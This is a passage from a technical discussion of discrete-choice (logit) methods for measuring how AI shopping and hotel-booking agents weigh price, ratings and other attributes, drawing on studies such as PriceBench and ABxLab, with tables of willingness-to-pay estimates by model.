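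The third option is to sort the prices into ten equal groups (deciles) and estimate a separate utility for each. This requires nine price weights instead of one, but it doesn't assume any particular shape for the relationship between price and utility. Kireyev used this method to find the sudden drop at about $200 in two small models, and to identify the models for which the cheapest rooms don't have the highest utility. GPT-5.4 Nano's utility was 0.62 higher in the second decile than in the first, so it would choose the slightly more expensive of two otherwise identical rooms about 65% of the time. A single price weight, linear or logarithmic, can't represent such a preference.

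Even the steep, apparently linear models had some curvature. Their utilities stayed above both fitted curves across the cheaper deciles and dropped only at the highest prices. A willingness to pay based on one slope would therefore be too low for a cheap room and too high for an expensive one. It is better to plot the deciles first, choose a curve that matches their shape, and state the price at which the willingness to pay applies. If an agent's utility drops suddenly at a certain price, two estimates, one for prices below the drop and one for prices above it, are more informative than an average.

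The choice of price curve affects willingness-to-pay amounts more than it affects the ranking of models. When Kireyev switched from log to linear price, no model moved more than three places and the rank correlation was 0.974. But the ratio of the highest willingness to pay to the lowest doubled, from 15.6 to 31.4.

An agent's choice may also depend on the gap between two prices rather than their level. Cherep and colleagues fitted a flexible curve (a fourth-order polynomial) to the percentage by which one product undercut the other. Agents were more likely to choose the cheaper product once it was clearly cheaper, but further cuts added little. Neither standard price form captures that flattening, so both would overstate the effect of a deep discount.

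The price weight can also change with the other information on the card. In the experiments by Buecheler and colleagues, each percentage point of extra price lowered GPT-4o's log-odds of picking a product by about 1.1 when the two products were otherwise identical. The effect fell to about 0.3 when the more expensive product carried a strong claim about its popularity, and to about 0.1 when one sentence described how many buyers kept that product and another how many returned the alternative. Some of this drop may come from averaging, because the price at which the more expensive product lost its advantage varied widely across the six product pairs, making the combined curve flatter than any single one. Still, a model with a single price weight would fit none of the three conditions well.

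Buecheler and colleagues find the break-even premium by interpolating between the two nearest prices they tested, so they don't need to choose a curve. For the strong popularity claim, this gave a premium of 12.9%, against 14.6% from a logistic regression. The two estimates are reassuringly close, but the direct method took 1,152 trials for that one claim, whereas a conjoint design estimates every attribute from the same choices. A sensible compromise is to fit the conjoint model first, then test its most important conversion directly. For Claude Sonnet 4, that would mean giving one of two matched products 0.1 more stars and a 35% higher price, and checking whether the agent splits its choices evenly.

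### Scale, and what the error term means at temperature 0

Choices alone can't distinguish an agent with large weights and large random errors from one with small weights and small errors. The conditional logit settles this by fixing the spread of the errors. As a result, the more closely an agent follows the formula, the larger its estimated weights on every attribute. The overall size of the weights is called the scale.

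For example, the simulated agent in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) has a weight of 0.15 on quality and −0.30 on price. It chooses by the logit formula after dividing every utility by a "temperature" of 1, and the paper also tests 0.5 and 2. This temperature is unrelated to the one used when a language model samples words. A temperature of 0.5 effectively doubles every weight, and a temperature of 2 halves it. An option that is ahead by one unit of utility beats a single rival 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 73% at 1 and 62% at 2. At all three temperatures, a unit of quality is worth half a unit of price.

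Real agents usually differ in both scale and taste. In the Hong Kong study, Gemini-3.1-Pro's price weight is 11 times that of Llama 3.3 70B (−13.25 against −1.17). If the two differed only in scale, all of Gemini's other weights would also be 11 times as large. But its weight on club access is only about 5 times as large, and its weight on the guest smartphone is almost the same (1.50 against 1.33). So Gemini chooses more consistently, but it also gives price more weight relative to the extras. This difference in taste shows in the willingness to pay for club access, which is HK$849 for Gemini and HK$1,874 for Llama.

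Kireyev found the same mixture across PriceBench. Models with a large price weight tended to have a large review weight too (a correlation of 0.55). If the weights measured taste alone, we would expect the opposite, since bargain hunters should care less about quality. The ratio of the two weights was almost unrelated to how well the choice model fitted (a correlation of −0.09), so ratios are the right way to compare what agents value. Forecasting sales still requires the raw weights, because an agent that slightly prefers one hotel might book it 55% of the time or 95%, depending on the scale.

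At temperature 0, the agent hardly ever changes its answer when a question is repeated, so the choice model's probabilities describe variation across pairs of rooms, not across repeats of the same pair. A 70% probability for a room means that, among many pairs in which one room leads by the same amount of $V$, the agent picks the leading room in about 70%. Reusens and colleagues likewise interpret the error as unobserved variation across dilemmas. They call the error normally distributed, although the logit they fit assumes extreme-value errors. This rarely matters in practice, because both assumptions lead to very similar S-shaped curves.

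The scale therefore depends partly on the researcher's formula. Suppose an agent values a high floor only when the room faces the harbour. A formula that adds separate values for floor and view will mispredict some of its choices, and these errors count as noise, which shrinks all the weights. Adding a term for the combination would raise the weights again, although the agent hasn't changed. A low scale may thus mean either that the agent is erratic or that the formula doesn't match the agent's rule. If a formula predicts every choice, there is no error left and the weights have no finite value.

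For the same reason, researchers should compare scales only on the same tasks with the same formula. Pseudo-R², which Kireyev uses to measure decisiveness, is one minus the ratio of the fitted choice model's log-likelihood to that of a model with no attributes. It rises when the options are further apart and the choices easier. The 0.92 for Gemini-3.1-Pro in Hong Kong and the 0.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash in ACES therefore don't show that the newer Gemini model is more consistent.

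### How precise the ratios are

A willingness to pay inherits uncertainty from both of its weights. The delta method estimates the combined uncertainty with a straight-line approximation. For a ratio $r = \beta_k/\beta_p$ with standard errors $s_k$ and $s_p$,

$$\left(\frac{s_r}{r}\right)^2 \approx \left(\frac{s_k}{\beta_k}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{s_p}{\beta_p}\right)^2 - \frac{2\,\text{cov}(\beta_k, \beta_p)}{\beta_k\,\beta_p}$$

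In the ACES estimates for Claude Sonnet 4, the standard error is 4.4% of the rating weight and 4.9% of the price weight. If the covariance is negligible, the ratio's standard error is 6.6%, and the 95% interval for the 35% headroom runs from 30% to 41%. The same calculation gives 57% to 78% for GPT-4.1 and 25% to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Willingness to pay for ratings is clearly higher for GPT-4.1 than for the other two models, but the difference between Claude and Gemini is less certain.

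These intervals are calculated as if each choice were independent, which often makes them too narrow. PriceBench collects eight answers about each pair of hotels. If something the formula omits, such as a hotel's location, makes a model more likely to choose that hotel, the same error affects all eight answers. Kireyev therefore resamples whole pairs, a method called the cluster bootstrap. Each of 500 rounds draws 450 pairs at random, allowing repeats, and refits every model. The spread of the results shows how much the estimates depend on which hotels happened to be in the study.

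The bootstrap can also produce asymmetric intervals, which the delta method can't. GPT-5.4's interval is nearly symmetric, so the delta method's linear approximation would be adequate for this model. Phi-4 Mini's interval extends about twice as far above its estimate as below it, because a small decrease in the price weight raises the ratio more than an equal increase lowers it.

When the price weight is close to zero, the ratio becomes meaningless. Kireyev also gave Phi-4 Mini the same hotels as JSON records, and its price weight was +0.03 with a standard error of 0.14, while its review weight was still 1.15. If the true price weight were −0.25, a review point would be worth $1,150, and if it were −0.01, nearly $29,000. With a positive price weight, the formula would give a negative amount. Kireyev leaves this cell blank, and in the main ranking reports a willingness to pay only when both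 weights are significant at the 0.001 level, as they were for 20 of 23 models.

Inverting the willingness-to-pay ratio gives a stable number. The inverted ratio is the number of review points that a 10% lower price would make up for in Phi-4 Mini's choices. With the JSON records, the estimate is within 0.03 points of zero, so a discount would barely influence the model.

A direct test of price sensitivity, the denominator in willingness to pay, is worth adding. Buecheler and colleagues show each agent two products that differ only in price. At a 10% difference, GPT-4o picked the more expensive one 1% of the time, while Amazon's Nova Micro did so 44% of the time. When one product carried a strong popularity claim, Nova Micro still preferred it at more than twice its rival's price. The price test shows that the model mostly ignores price, so no premium can be estimated. Without that test, the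 result would look like a very strong preference for popular products.

Their study also shows that a large number of trials can give false confidence. Each condition has 1,152 trials but only six product pairs, and bootstrap intervals based on so few clusters can be too narrow. For the strong popularity claim, GPT-4o's premium ranged from 10% for one pair to more than 26% for another. Claude Sonnet's combined premium was 1.8%, while the median of its six pairs was 10%. The combined figure is lower because the pairs that lose their advantage early pull down the average curve. Finding out which figure is typical would require testing more products, since repeating trials with the same six pairs would not narrow this range.

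A ranking of models can be uncertain even when the estimate for each model is precise. Among the 20 models with a usable willingness-to-pay estimate, 148 of the 190 pairs have intervals that don't overlap. Phi-4 Mini came first in 99.6% of the bootstrap rounds, but many models ranked next to each other in the middle can't be told apart.

### Average marginal effects

Cherep and colleagues report their main results in percentage points of choice probability instead of utility weights. Their data have one row for each of the two products in a trial, with an outcome of 1 for the chosen product and 0 for the other. They fit a linear probability model, regressing this outcome on whether the product was cheaper, higher rated, seen first or accompanied by a persuasive message. The model includes a constant for each trial, so it compares only the two products in that trial. Each result is an average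 marginal effect, the average change in the probability of being chosen.

An effect of 30 points for "cheaper" means that the agent picked the cheaper product 30 percentage points more often than the more expensive one, or about 65% of the time against 35%. Readers can understand this without knowing what a logit is. The method also gives results similar to a logit's, with a correlation of about 0.93 when Cherep and colleagues computed marginal effects both ways.

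The drawback is that the effect depends on the product pairs in the experiment. For Llama 4 Maverick, the effect of being cheaper was 30.2 points in the original pairs and 93.2 in pairs with equal ratings. A logit with fixed weights produces nearly the same pattern, so the difference doesn't show that the model gives price three times as much weight when ratings are equal. An effect of 93.2 points corresponds to a utility advantage of about 3.4 for the cheaper product. Suppose the higher-rated product has an advantage of 4.2 and is equally likely to be the cheaper or the more expensive one. The price effect then falls to about 30 points with the same price weight, because the rating advantage favors the more expensive product in half the pairs. The same two weights predict a rating effect of 70 points, close to the 64.7 that Cherep and colleagues found.

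This reconstruction is rough because the matched experiment used different products and the price and rating gaps varied in size. It still shows that an average marginal effect can change greatly while the agent's weights stay the same. Average marginal effects are useful for describing what happened on a given set of pages, but a forecast for other pages should start from the weights.

The effects also can't be converted into a willingness to pay, because a $1 saving and a $50 saving both count as "cheaper". Dividing the rating effect by the price effect would only compare two yes-or-no advantages whose typical sizes depend on the catalogue. But the trials record the actual prices and ratings, so refitting the model with log price and the rating in points would give a price headroom for each agent.

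## When a weighted sum does not describe the choices

The conditional logit estimates a weight for each attribute even if the agent does not choose by a weighted sum. An agent that always buys the better-rated product, and compares prices only when the ratings are nearly equal, can still produce ordinary-looking weights for rating and price. A seller who uses those weights to calculate how far it can raise its price may charge more than the agent will ever pay, or offer a discount that does not affect the agent's choice.

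### What the formula takes for granted

In a weighted sum, attributes compensate for each other, so a big enough discount makes up for any shortfall. If 0.1 stars are worth $10 to an agent, a kettle rated 0.1 stars below its rival becomes equally attractive when its seller cuts the price by $10, and a kettle rated half a star below needs a $50 cut.

The logit also assumes that adding an option leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. For any two products A and B,

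$$\frac{P_A}{P_B} = e^{V_A - V_B}$$

and no third product appears in the formula. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose an agent buys kettle A 60% of the time and kettle B 40%, and B's seller then lists the same kettle again in another colour. The logit keeps the odds of A against B at 60 to 40 and gives the copy the same share as B, so it predicts 43% for A and 29% for each version of B. An agent that doesn't care about colour would more plausibly go on buying A 60% of the time and split the other 40% between the two colours. B's seller would be wrong to expect extra sales from the duplicate listing.

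Experiments that show only pairs provide no evidence on this point, and they can also miss an agent that narrows down a long list before comparing products. When shown more than three products, the simulated shoppers in *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) first eliminate some of them, one attribute at a time, and then add up weighted attributes only for those that remain. A buying agent that did this would follow a weighted sum in every pair or triple, but on a page of eight products it might drop the best one overall because it fell short on a single attribute.

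### How a ranked rule produces ordinary-looking weights

An agent that follows a lexicographic rule chooses on the most important attribute alone and considers the next only to break ties. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (Cao, Nock and Davis, 2026) simulates a looser version, the lexicographic semiorder, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed. Under this rule, differences too small to notice count as ties.

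A hypothetical agent buys the higher-rated of two kettles if their ratings differ by at least 0.2 stars, and otherwise buys the cheaper one. A researcher shows it four kinds of pairs in equal numbers, with the higher-rated kettle always costing more, and fits a logit to its choices with price in dollars.

| Rating advantage | Extra price | Agent buys the higher-rated kettle | Probability from the fitted logit |
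|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 stars | $5 | Never | 71% |
| 0.1 stars | $20 | Never | 24% |
| 0.2 stars | $5 | Always | 92% |
| 0.2 stars | $20 | Always | 60% |

The fitted weights are 15.8 per star and −0.137 per dollar. Both have the expected sign, and their ratio implies that 0.1 stars is worth about $11.50. The pseudo-R² is 0.24, which is higher than the 0.13 for Qwen3 4B, a model that Kireyev counts as responding to the attributes in PriceBench. But this agent would pay nothing extra for 0.1 stars and any price for 0.2. A seller who gained 0.1 stars over an otherwise identical rival and raised the price by $8 would lose every sale.

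Suppose an agent chooses the lower price when two ratings differ by only 0.1 stars, but the higher rating when they differ by more. It compares three kettles two at a time: 4.4 stars for $20, 4.5 stars for $25 and 4.6 stars for $30. It chooses the 4.4-star kettle over the 4.5 and the 4.5 over the 4.6, but the 4.6 over the 4.4. A weighted sum gives each kettle a single score, so it could produce this cycle only through random error. Researchers can therefore test for such thresholds with a few dozen triples like this one.

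A strict ranked rule, which counts even the smallest rating difference, is harder to detect. If the smallest rating gap in the experiment is 0.1 stars and the widest price gap is $20, a weighted sum in which 0.1 stars is worth more than $20 makes the same choice in every pair. The researcher can't distinguish the rule from a very heavy weight on ratings without testing wider price gaps.

### What ABxLab found

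The best-known evidence for ranked rules in shopping agents comes from ABxLab. Cherep and colleagues gave 17 models 50 pairs of products from the catalogue of a mock web shop. Each agent had the two product pages open in separate browser tabs and was told to add the best product to the cart. Each pair appeared in three versions: with no added message, with a message on one product, and with the same message on the other. Using ten messages, such as "This product is a best seller!", gave 1,500 set-ups. The researchers then repeated the experiment on new pairs with equal ratings, and again on those pairs with equal prices as well, for more than 80,000 trials in total. For comparison, 30 people each made 50 choices from the original set-ups.

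The table shows how many percentage points more often an agent chose a product when it was the higher-rated or the cheaper of the two.

| | Higher rated | Cheaper | Cheaper, with equal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4 Mini | 81.2 | 12.4 | 55.5 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 65.6 | 6.4 | −6.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 |
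| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | Not tested |

Fourteen of the 17 models favoured the higher-rated product, by 34 to 81 points. A lower price had a statistically significant effect of 15 to 34 points for 13 models. When ratings were equal, the price effect grew for 15 models and shrank for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini. The growth was trivial for GPT-4.1 Nano, which nearly always bought the first product it saw. When prices were also equal, the previously cheaper product had no significant advantage with any model. The agents had therefore reacted to the displayed price and not to something else that cheap products share.

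The added messages also had more influence when the other differences were removed. For GPT-5, their effect rose from 13 points in the original pairs to 22 with equal ratings and 53 with equal ratings and prices. Cherep and colleagues infer that agents consider the attributes in order, choosing by rating if the ratings differ, then by price if the prices differ, and by the message only if both are equal.

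The human effects are much smaller, and neither the rating effect nor the price effect is statistically significant. They are also averages across 30 people with different tastes, which may hide strong reactions in individuals. An agent's figure comes from a single model, so averaging may explain part of the difference between 65 points and 5.

A ranked rule isn't needed to explain the jump in Llama 4 Maverick's price effect from 30 to 93 points, because a logit with fixed weights produces nearly the same pattern, as the previous section showed. The product pairs also changed. For the original experiment, Cherep and colleagues sorted each category by price and paired neighbours, so the two prices were often close. To find products with equal ratings, they searched up to ten places along the price list, which probably widened the price gaps. Wider gaps would have increased the price effect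 even for an agent that ignored ratings.

A smaller experiment with three products at a time only partly fits the ranked rule. Being the highest rated raised a product's chances by 74 to 98 percentage points across six models, but being the cheapest still added 42 to 57. If price only broke ties in rating, its effect should be smaller than that, unless many of the 20 trios had tied ratings. The agents' written reasoning is also inconclusive. The attributes GPT-4o identified in it matched the measured effects, but Cherep and colleagues concede that the full order of rating, price and message is hard to see there.

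### Sizes and switches

In a weighted sum, a $40 saving should count for more than a $4 saving, but the agents seemed to respond to which product was cheaper and hardly at all to how much cheaper it was. Cherep and colleagues also tested pairs with small, moderate and large price gaps but similar ratings, and pairs with varying ratings but similar prices. Doubling the price had only a modest effect, and an extra rating point rarely made a significant difference except to Claude Sonnet 4.

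Any logit would produce some of that flattening, because a product that already wins 97% of choices at a 20% discount can gain only 3 more points, however deep the discount. If there is a threshold, the curve should level off well below 100%, or the log-odds should stop rising. Plotting the log-odds of each model's choices against the price gap would distinguish the two explanations better than plotting percentages.

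The same difficulty affects the experiments with user profiles. Cherep and colleagues added one sentence about the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget." When the profile said that the user highly values experts' recommendations, six models followed the recommendation almost every time, and price and rating nearly stopped mattering. When it said that the user distrusts experts, the recommendation had almost no effect. The project's website describes such preferences as acting "almost like hard rules". Measured in percentage points, though, a large increase in one attribute's weight looks much like a hard rule, because the other attributes can then change few choices.

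The pairing design can't distinguish between these explanations. The original pairs differ by at most 10 points on the shop's 100-point rating scale, and the more expensive product costs at most 50% more. This keeps the comparisons realistic, but no agent in the main experiment had to decide whether a slightly better rating justifies paying three times as much. ABxLab shows that ratings usually dominate price within that range, which is useful to know for ordinary shopping. To show that an agent refuses to trade rating against price, a researcher would have to keep a small rating gap fixed and raise the price premium to 50%, 100% and 200%, because an agent following a strict ranked rule would make the same choice each time.

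### Three breakdowns in one model

When Reusens and colleagues told Gemini-3.1-Pro nothing about the user, it traded attributes against each other, and a weighted sum fitted its choices among the Hong Kong rooms very well. After they added a description of the user, the same method failed in three ways.

When Gemini was told that the user was a student who wants to travel the world as cheaply as possible, price alone predicted its choices perfectly. A larger price weight always makes these choices more probable, so the likelihood has no peak and the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. Statisticians call this perfect separation. Some programs report an error, while others stop at an arbitrary point and print a huge price weight with an even larger standard error and a pseudo-R² close to 1. Dividing another attribute's weight by that price weight gives a willingness to pay near zero, and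 the exact amount depends on when the search stopped.

The researcher should then report the rule and the share of choices it predicts. Because prices in this experiment differ in steps of HK$400, the researcher can also say that none of the packages of extras Gemini turned down at that price gap was worth HK$400 to it. Random pairing gives both rooms the same price in about 48 of the 240 pairs. These pairs are worth analyzing separately because they can show which other attributes affect the agent's choice when prices are equal.

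An agent that almost always follows one rule is more likely to mislead the analyst than one that always does, because the software reports no problem. With the same student description, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o took the cheapest room in more than 95% of pairs. The logit still produced estimates for both, including −HK$190 for club access with Llama and −HK$20 for a harbour view with GPT-4o. Each model passed over the cheapest room in fewer than 12 of its 240 choices, so the estimated value of every extra rests on very few informative choices. Llama's negative estimate for club access was significant at the 99% level, but "almost always takes the cheapest room" is still a better description of how it books.

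The opposite failure occurred with the business traveller mentioned earlier, whose employer was paying for a comfortable stay. Gemini's willingness to pay for club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562. If its weight on club access stayed the same, its price weight must have shrunk from −13.25 to about −0.12. The other amounts also rose, by a factor of 26 for free cancellation and 131 for the guest smartphone. When every amount rises at once, a price weight close to zero is a much more likely cause than a large increase in the weight on every extra.

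A lower bound within the tested prices should then replace the money figure, as described earlier for the sales phrases. Ratios between attributes other than price remain usable, since they don't involve the price weight. Gemini's weight on club access was about 3.2 times its weight on a harbour view without a description of the user, and about 5.4 times with the business traveller. Its relative weights on these attributes therefore changed as well, which the inflated amounts conceal.

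Reusens and colleagues then gave the business traveller a history of three bookings, all for the more expensive room. Gemini's price weight turned positive, so the willingness-to-pay formula gave every desirable extra a negative value. They suggest that the model equated price with comfort, and they call the result economically incoherent. Gemini may instead have continued the pattern in the examples, which would be a reasonable way to use a customer's history. In either case, a price increase can't offset an improvement, because both make the room more likely to be chosen. The output should therefore include the price weight with its standard error and the share of choices that went to the more expensive room, but omit willingness to pay.

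A clearly positive price weight means a seller could win more bookings from this agent by charging more. If the weight is too close to zero for its sign to be reliable, as with Phi-4 Mini and JSON records, it shows only that price had no measurable effect. Both signs need checking before the club weight is divided by the price weight to estimate willingness to pay, because two wrong signs cancel. An agent that prefers high prices and avoids club access would appear to have a normal, positive willingness to pay for the club.

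For agents already in use, Reusens and colleagues recommend testing whether the implied trade-offs make sense, including whether the agent prefers lower prices. If one attribute decides every choice, they would replace the agent's judgement with a rule people can read.

### Comparing the weights with presentation order

A choice model with price and quality terms can predict an agent's choices accurately even when those terms contribute nothing. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues show this in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (2026), using two versions of the language model Qwen3.5. The models, answering as a patient, a physician or an operations manager, chose between ways of running a hospital emergency department that differed in average waiting time and in the weekly opening hours of a minor injuries unit. The researchers estimated weights from 24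 pairs of options and tested them on 31 others, showing each pair in both orders.

For the smaller, 9-billion-parameter version, the weights predicted between 85.5% and 90.3% of the new choices. A model with only one term, for whichever option came first, scored the same in every role, because both predicted the first option every time.

To detect smaller improvements, Boresta and colleagues use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice, coded as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. For the 27-billion-parameter version, adding the two outcomes reduced the score from 0.170 to 0.095 in the patient role and from 0.213 to 0.142 in the operations role. In the physician role, the score improved by only 0.009, with an interval from −0.030 to 0.048. Yet in that role the model picked the better option in all ten tests where one option was better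 on both outcomes, and its fitted weights looked reasonable. Passing a dominance test and having plausible weights are therefore not enough to show that a weighted sum describes a model's choices.

A shopping study can make the same comparison without collecting more data. The researcher refits the logit with only the position terms and checks how much price, rating and the other attributes improve predictions for pairs left out of the fit. They add little or nothing for position-locked models. The comparison also identifies agents that pass the position screen but follow the attributes only weakly.

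### Adding interactions and thresholds

If the attributes do improve the predictions, the next check is whether their weights stay constant. An interaction term lets the weight on one attribute depend on another. To test for a ranked rule in pairs, the researcher can add a term that applies only when the ratings tie:

$$V_A - V_B = \beta_r\,\Delta r + \beta_p\,\Delta p + \delta\, T\,\Delta p$$

Here $\Delta r$ and $\Delta p$ are the differences in rating and price, and $T$ is 1 when the ratings are equal and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum implies that $\delta$ is zero. Under a ranked rule, $\beta_p$ is close to zero and $\delta$ is strongly negative, because price matters only in ties. A researcher could run this test on the ABxLab trials by combining the original pairs with the equal-rating pairs and entering the actual price difference. An agent may also choose more consistently when ratings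 tie, which would enlarge every weight in those pairs. Checking whether the weight on another attribute also changes would help detect this.

A threshold term models the effect of the rating gap as a step instead of a straight line. For the invented kettle agent, a term that equals 1 when the gap reaches 0.2 stars predicts every choice in the table. The logit then separates perfectly, which is the right outcome because the researcher has found the rule and can report it. Several cut-offs are worth trying on one half of the pairs, using the other half to confirm the best one.

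Seven attributes allow 21 pairwise interactions, so with a few hundred choices some will look significant by chance. It is better to pick a few in advance, starting with the interaction between price and rating. Interactions may also not matter. Buecheler and colleagues showed GPT-4o every combination of three sales messages, one claiming popularity, one citing experts and one warning of scarcity. They detected no interactions in either the log-odds or the price premiums, but with only six product pairs they can't rule out moderate ones.

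### Predicting choices the model has not seen

A more general check is to predict choices that were not used to estimate the weights. The split should keep all versions of a product pair together, in either the estimation data or the test data. In PriceBench, for example, splitting the answers at random would put the same two hotels in both sets and make the predictions look better than they are.

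Even a model that predicts choices well may not give usable weights. In a survey that Cao and colleagues reanalysed, 822 people each chose 16 times between two energy policies with four attributes. A logit fitted to ten of a person's choices usually predicted five or six of the remaining six correctly. For 642 of those people, however, at least one predicted probability was exactly 0 or 1, a sign that the estimated weights had grown without limit because ten choices are too few to determine four weights.

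Fitting a flexible model to the same choices shows whether the weighted sum is missing something. In one simulation study, no method was best for every choice rule. When choices followed a lexicographic semiorder, a neural network did best with 300 choice sets, and a generalised additive model did best with 100 or fewer. The additive model still adds up the attributes but lets each follow its own curve. Flexible models need enough data, though, and the additive model fitted the study's real survey worst of the four methods. An agent can easily answer several hundred choice sets. With that much data, if a flexible model predicts unseen pairs much better than the weighted sum does, that is a reason to look for thresholds or interactions before quoting any willingness to pay.

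### From pairs to longer lists

The weights PriceBench estimated from pairs of hotels correctly predicted which of five hotels an agent chose 42% to 52% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Kireyev also found that the chosen hotel was among the top two predictions 66% to 84% of the time, compared with 40% by chance. The hotels in these 300 tasks came from the same pool as the pairs, so the tasks test the weights on new combinations and a longer list, but not on unfamiliar hotels.

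The hit rate is informative when compared with the average probability that the logit gives its predicted choice. If that average is 50%, the prediction should be right only about half the time, so a hit rate of about 50% doesn't count against the weights. A hit rate far below the average would mean that the agent's choices from the longer list are less predictable than the weights imply, or that the agent uses a different rule for that list.

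The price weights changed with the length of the list. When Kireyev re-estimated them from the five-hotel choices, Gemma2 9B's weakened from −5.71 to −3.49 and Phi-4 Mini's from −0.76 to −0.48, while Qwen3 4B's strengthened from −1.59 to −2.61. The three-hotel tasks ranked the models by price sensitivity in nearly the same order as the pairs, although several models in the middle of the ranking reacted more strongly to price. Willingness to pay would change only if the agents weighed price differently relative to quality, and without the matching weights on review scores, it isn't clear whether they did or whether they became more or less consistent overall.

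To test the independence of irrelevant alternatives separately, the researcher can show the agent the same two hotels alone and then with a third that resembles one of them, and count how often it books each of the original two. If the odds between those two stay the same with the third hotel present, over a few hundred such sets, the logit is safe for forecasting shares on pages that list more hotels. If the third hotel takes most of its bookings from the one it resembles, a nested logit will forecast those shares better, because it groups similar options and lets them compete more closely with each other.

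## What tested agents pay for quality

Of the 28 models in PriceBench, 23 passed the position screen. For 20 of those, Kireyev could estimate both the price and review weights precisely enough to calculate a willingness to pay. The table shows what each model would pay for one more point of guest review score (out of ten) at a nightly rate of $250.

| Model | Value of one review point | 95% interval | Weight on log price |
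|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | $68 | $59–78 | −5.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | $107 | $94–121 | −7.02 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | $119 | $108–131 | −5.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | $127 | $109–147 | −1.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $139 | $122–157 | −4.75 |
| Phi-4 14B | $202 | $181–228 | −3.27 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | $203 | $179–233 | −1.37 |
| Gemma3 27B | $210 | $191–233 | −4.38 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $222 | $203–246 | −4.56 |
| Qwen3 8B | $263 | $220–321 | −0.55 |
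| Phi-3 Medium | $276 | $240–309 | −2.18 |
| Gemma3 4B | $337 | $291–396 | −1.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | $340 | $284–438 | −0.67 |
| Gemma3 12B | $410 | $367–461 | −2.15 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | $417 | $377–469 | −2.42 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $500 | $446–572 | −2.47 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | $511 | $414–677 | −0.40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | $525 | $428–656 | −0.92 |
| Phi-3 Mini | $646 | $501–926 | −0.47 |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,071 | $819–1,574 | −0.76 |

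The highest value is about 16 times the lowest, with a 95% interval of 12 to 24 times. A full review point is a large difference between two hotels. For a tenth of a point, such as 8.3 instead of 8.2, the weights imply that GPT-5.4 would pay about $11 more on a $250 room, a model at the median of $269 per point would pay about $28 more, and Phi-4 Mini would pay about $134 more.

Models from the same company can value reviews very differently. A review point is worth $107 to GPT-5.4, $222 to GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 to GPT-5.4 Nano. From GPT-5.4 to Nano, the price weight falls from 7.02 to 2.47, while the review weight implied by these figures rises from about 3.0 to 4.9. Nano therefore trades off price and reviews differently from the larger model, rather than just being less consistent. A company that switches to Nano to save on computing costs gets an agent that will pay almost five times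 as much for a review point.

The differences also affect how much the agents spend. On the same pairs of hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. For a company that books 1,000 nights a year, the $146 gap would come to $146,000 a year. Even among the models that chose most consistently, the average ranged from $247 to $346 a night.

The average price a model books depends on more than how it trades price against review scores. Gemma2 9B values a review point less than GPT-5.4 does, but it didn't book cheaper rooms on average. Stars, breakfast and free cancellation also influence the choice. For several models in the middle of the price-sensitivity ranking, breakfast and cancellation mattered about as much as stars and review scores.

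### Capability and consistency

Kireyev concludes that more capable models choose more consistently, but that capability doesn't predict whether they favour price or quality. GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen3 4B, for example, value a review point at almost the same amount, $119 and $127 respectively, but GPT-4.1 Mini's price weight is more than three times as large. The weights imply that, between otherwise identical hotels at $200 and $250, GPT-4.1 Mini would choose the cheaper one 78% of the time and Qwen3 4B 59% of the time.

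Kireyev measured capability with a public index from Artificial Analysis that scores models from 0 to 100. Across the 18 usable models it covers, the index correlated at 0.63 with pseudo-R², which measures how well the attributes explain a model's choices, and at 0.71 with the size of the price weight. Its correlation with willingness to pay ranged from −0.35 to 0.03, depending on which models Kireyev included, and was never statistically significant.

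A simpler test by Buecheler and colleagues, using products that differed only in price, supports the link with consistency. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet each chose the product priced 10% higher 1% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B never did. The smaller models GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku chose it 35% and 18% of the time. Taste can't explain those choices, because the more expensive product offered nothing extra.

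Still, the correlations come from a small cross-section of models that differ in much besides capability, including training data and training methods, either of which could make a model more consistent. Among open-weight models alone, the index had a correlation of at most 0.27 with the consistency measures, although most of these models scored between 1 and 7, so the index hardly separates them. Parameter count, a rough measure of size, had a higher correlation of 0.62 with the price weight across 15 open-weight models. But the smaller Qwen3 models respond more strongly to price, with the 4B version ahead of the 8B and the 8B ahead of the 30B-A3B. Kireyev suggests testing one model at different levels of compression, which would keep the training the same.

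The claim that capability is unrelated to the direction of the trade-off is less certain. With 18 models, the observed correlation of −0.35 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.14. The table also shows that in five of the six model families with at least two estimates (GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1, Gemma3, Phi-4 and Phi-3, but not Qwen3), the largest model values a review point less than the smallest does. Six families are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern is a reason to treat the question as open.

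### Hotel-room extras and human guests

Reusens and colleagues compare their three models with people who answered the same type of question. The human values come from Masiero, Heo and Pan (2015), the study of Hong Kong guests that supplied the experiment's room features. The table shows, in Hong Kong dollars, these values beside the models' values when the prompt contained no information about the user. Each model has two figures, one for each order of the rooms.

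| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Alcohol in the minibar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
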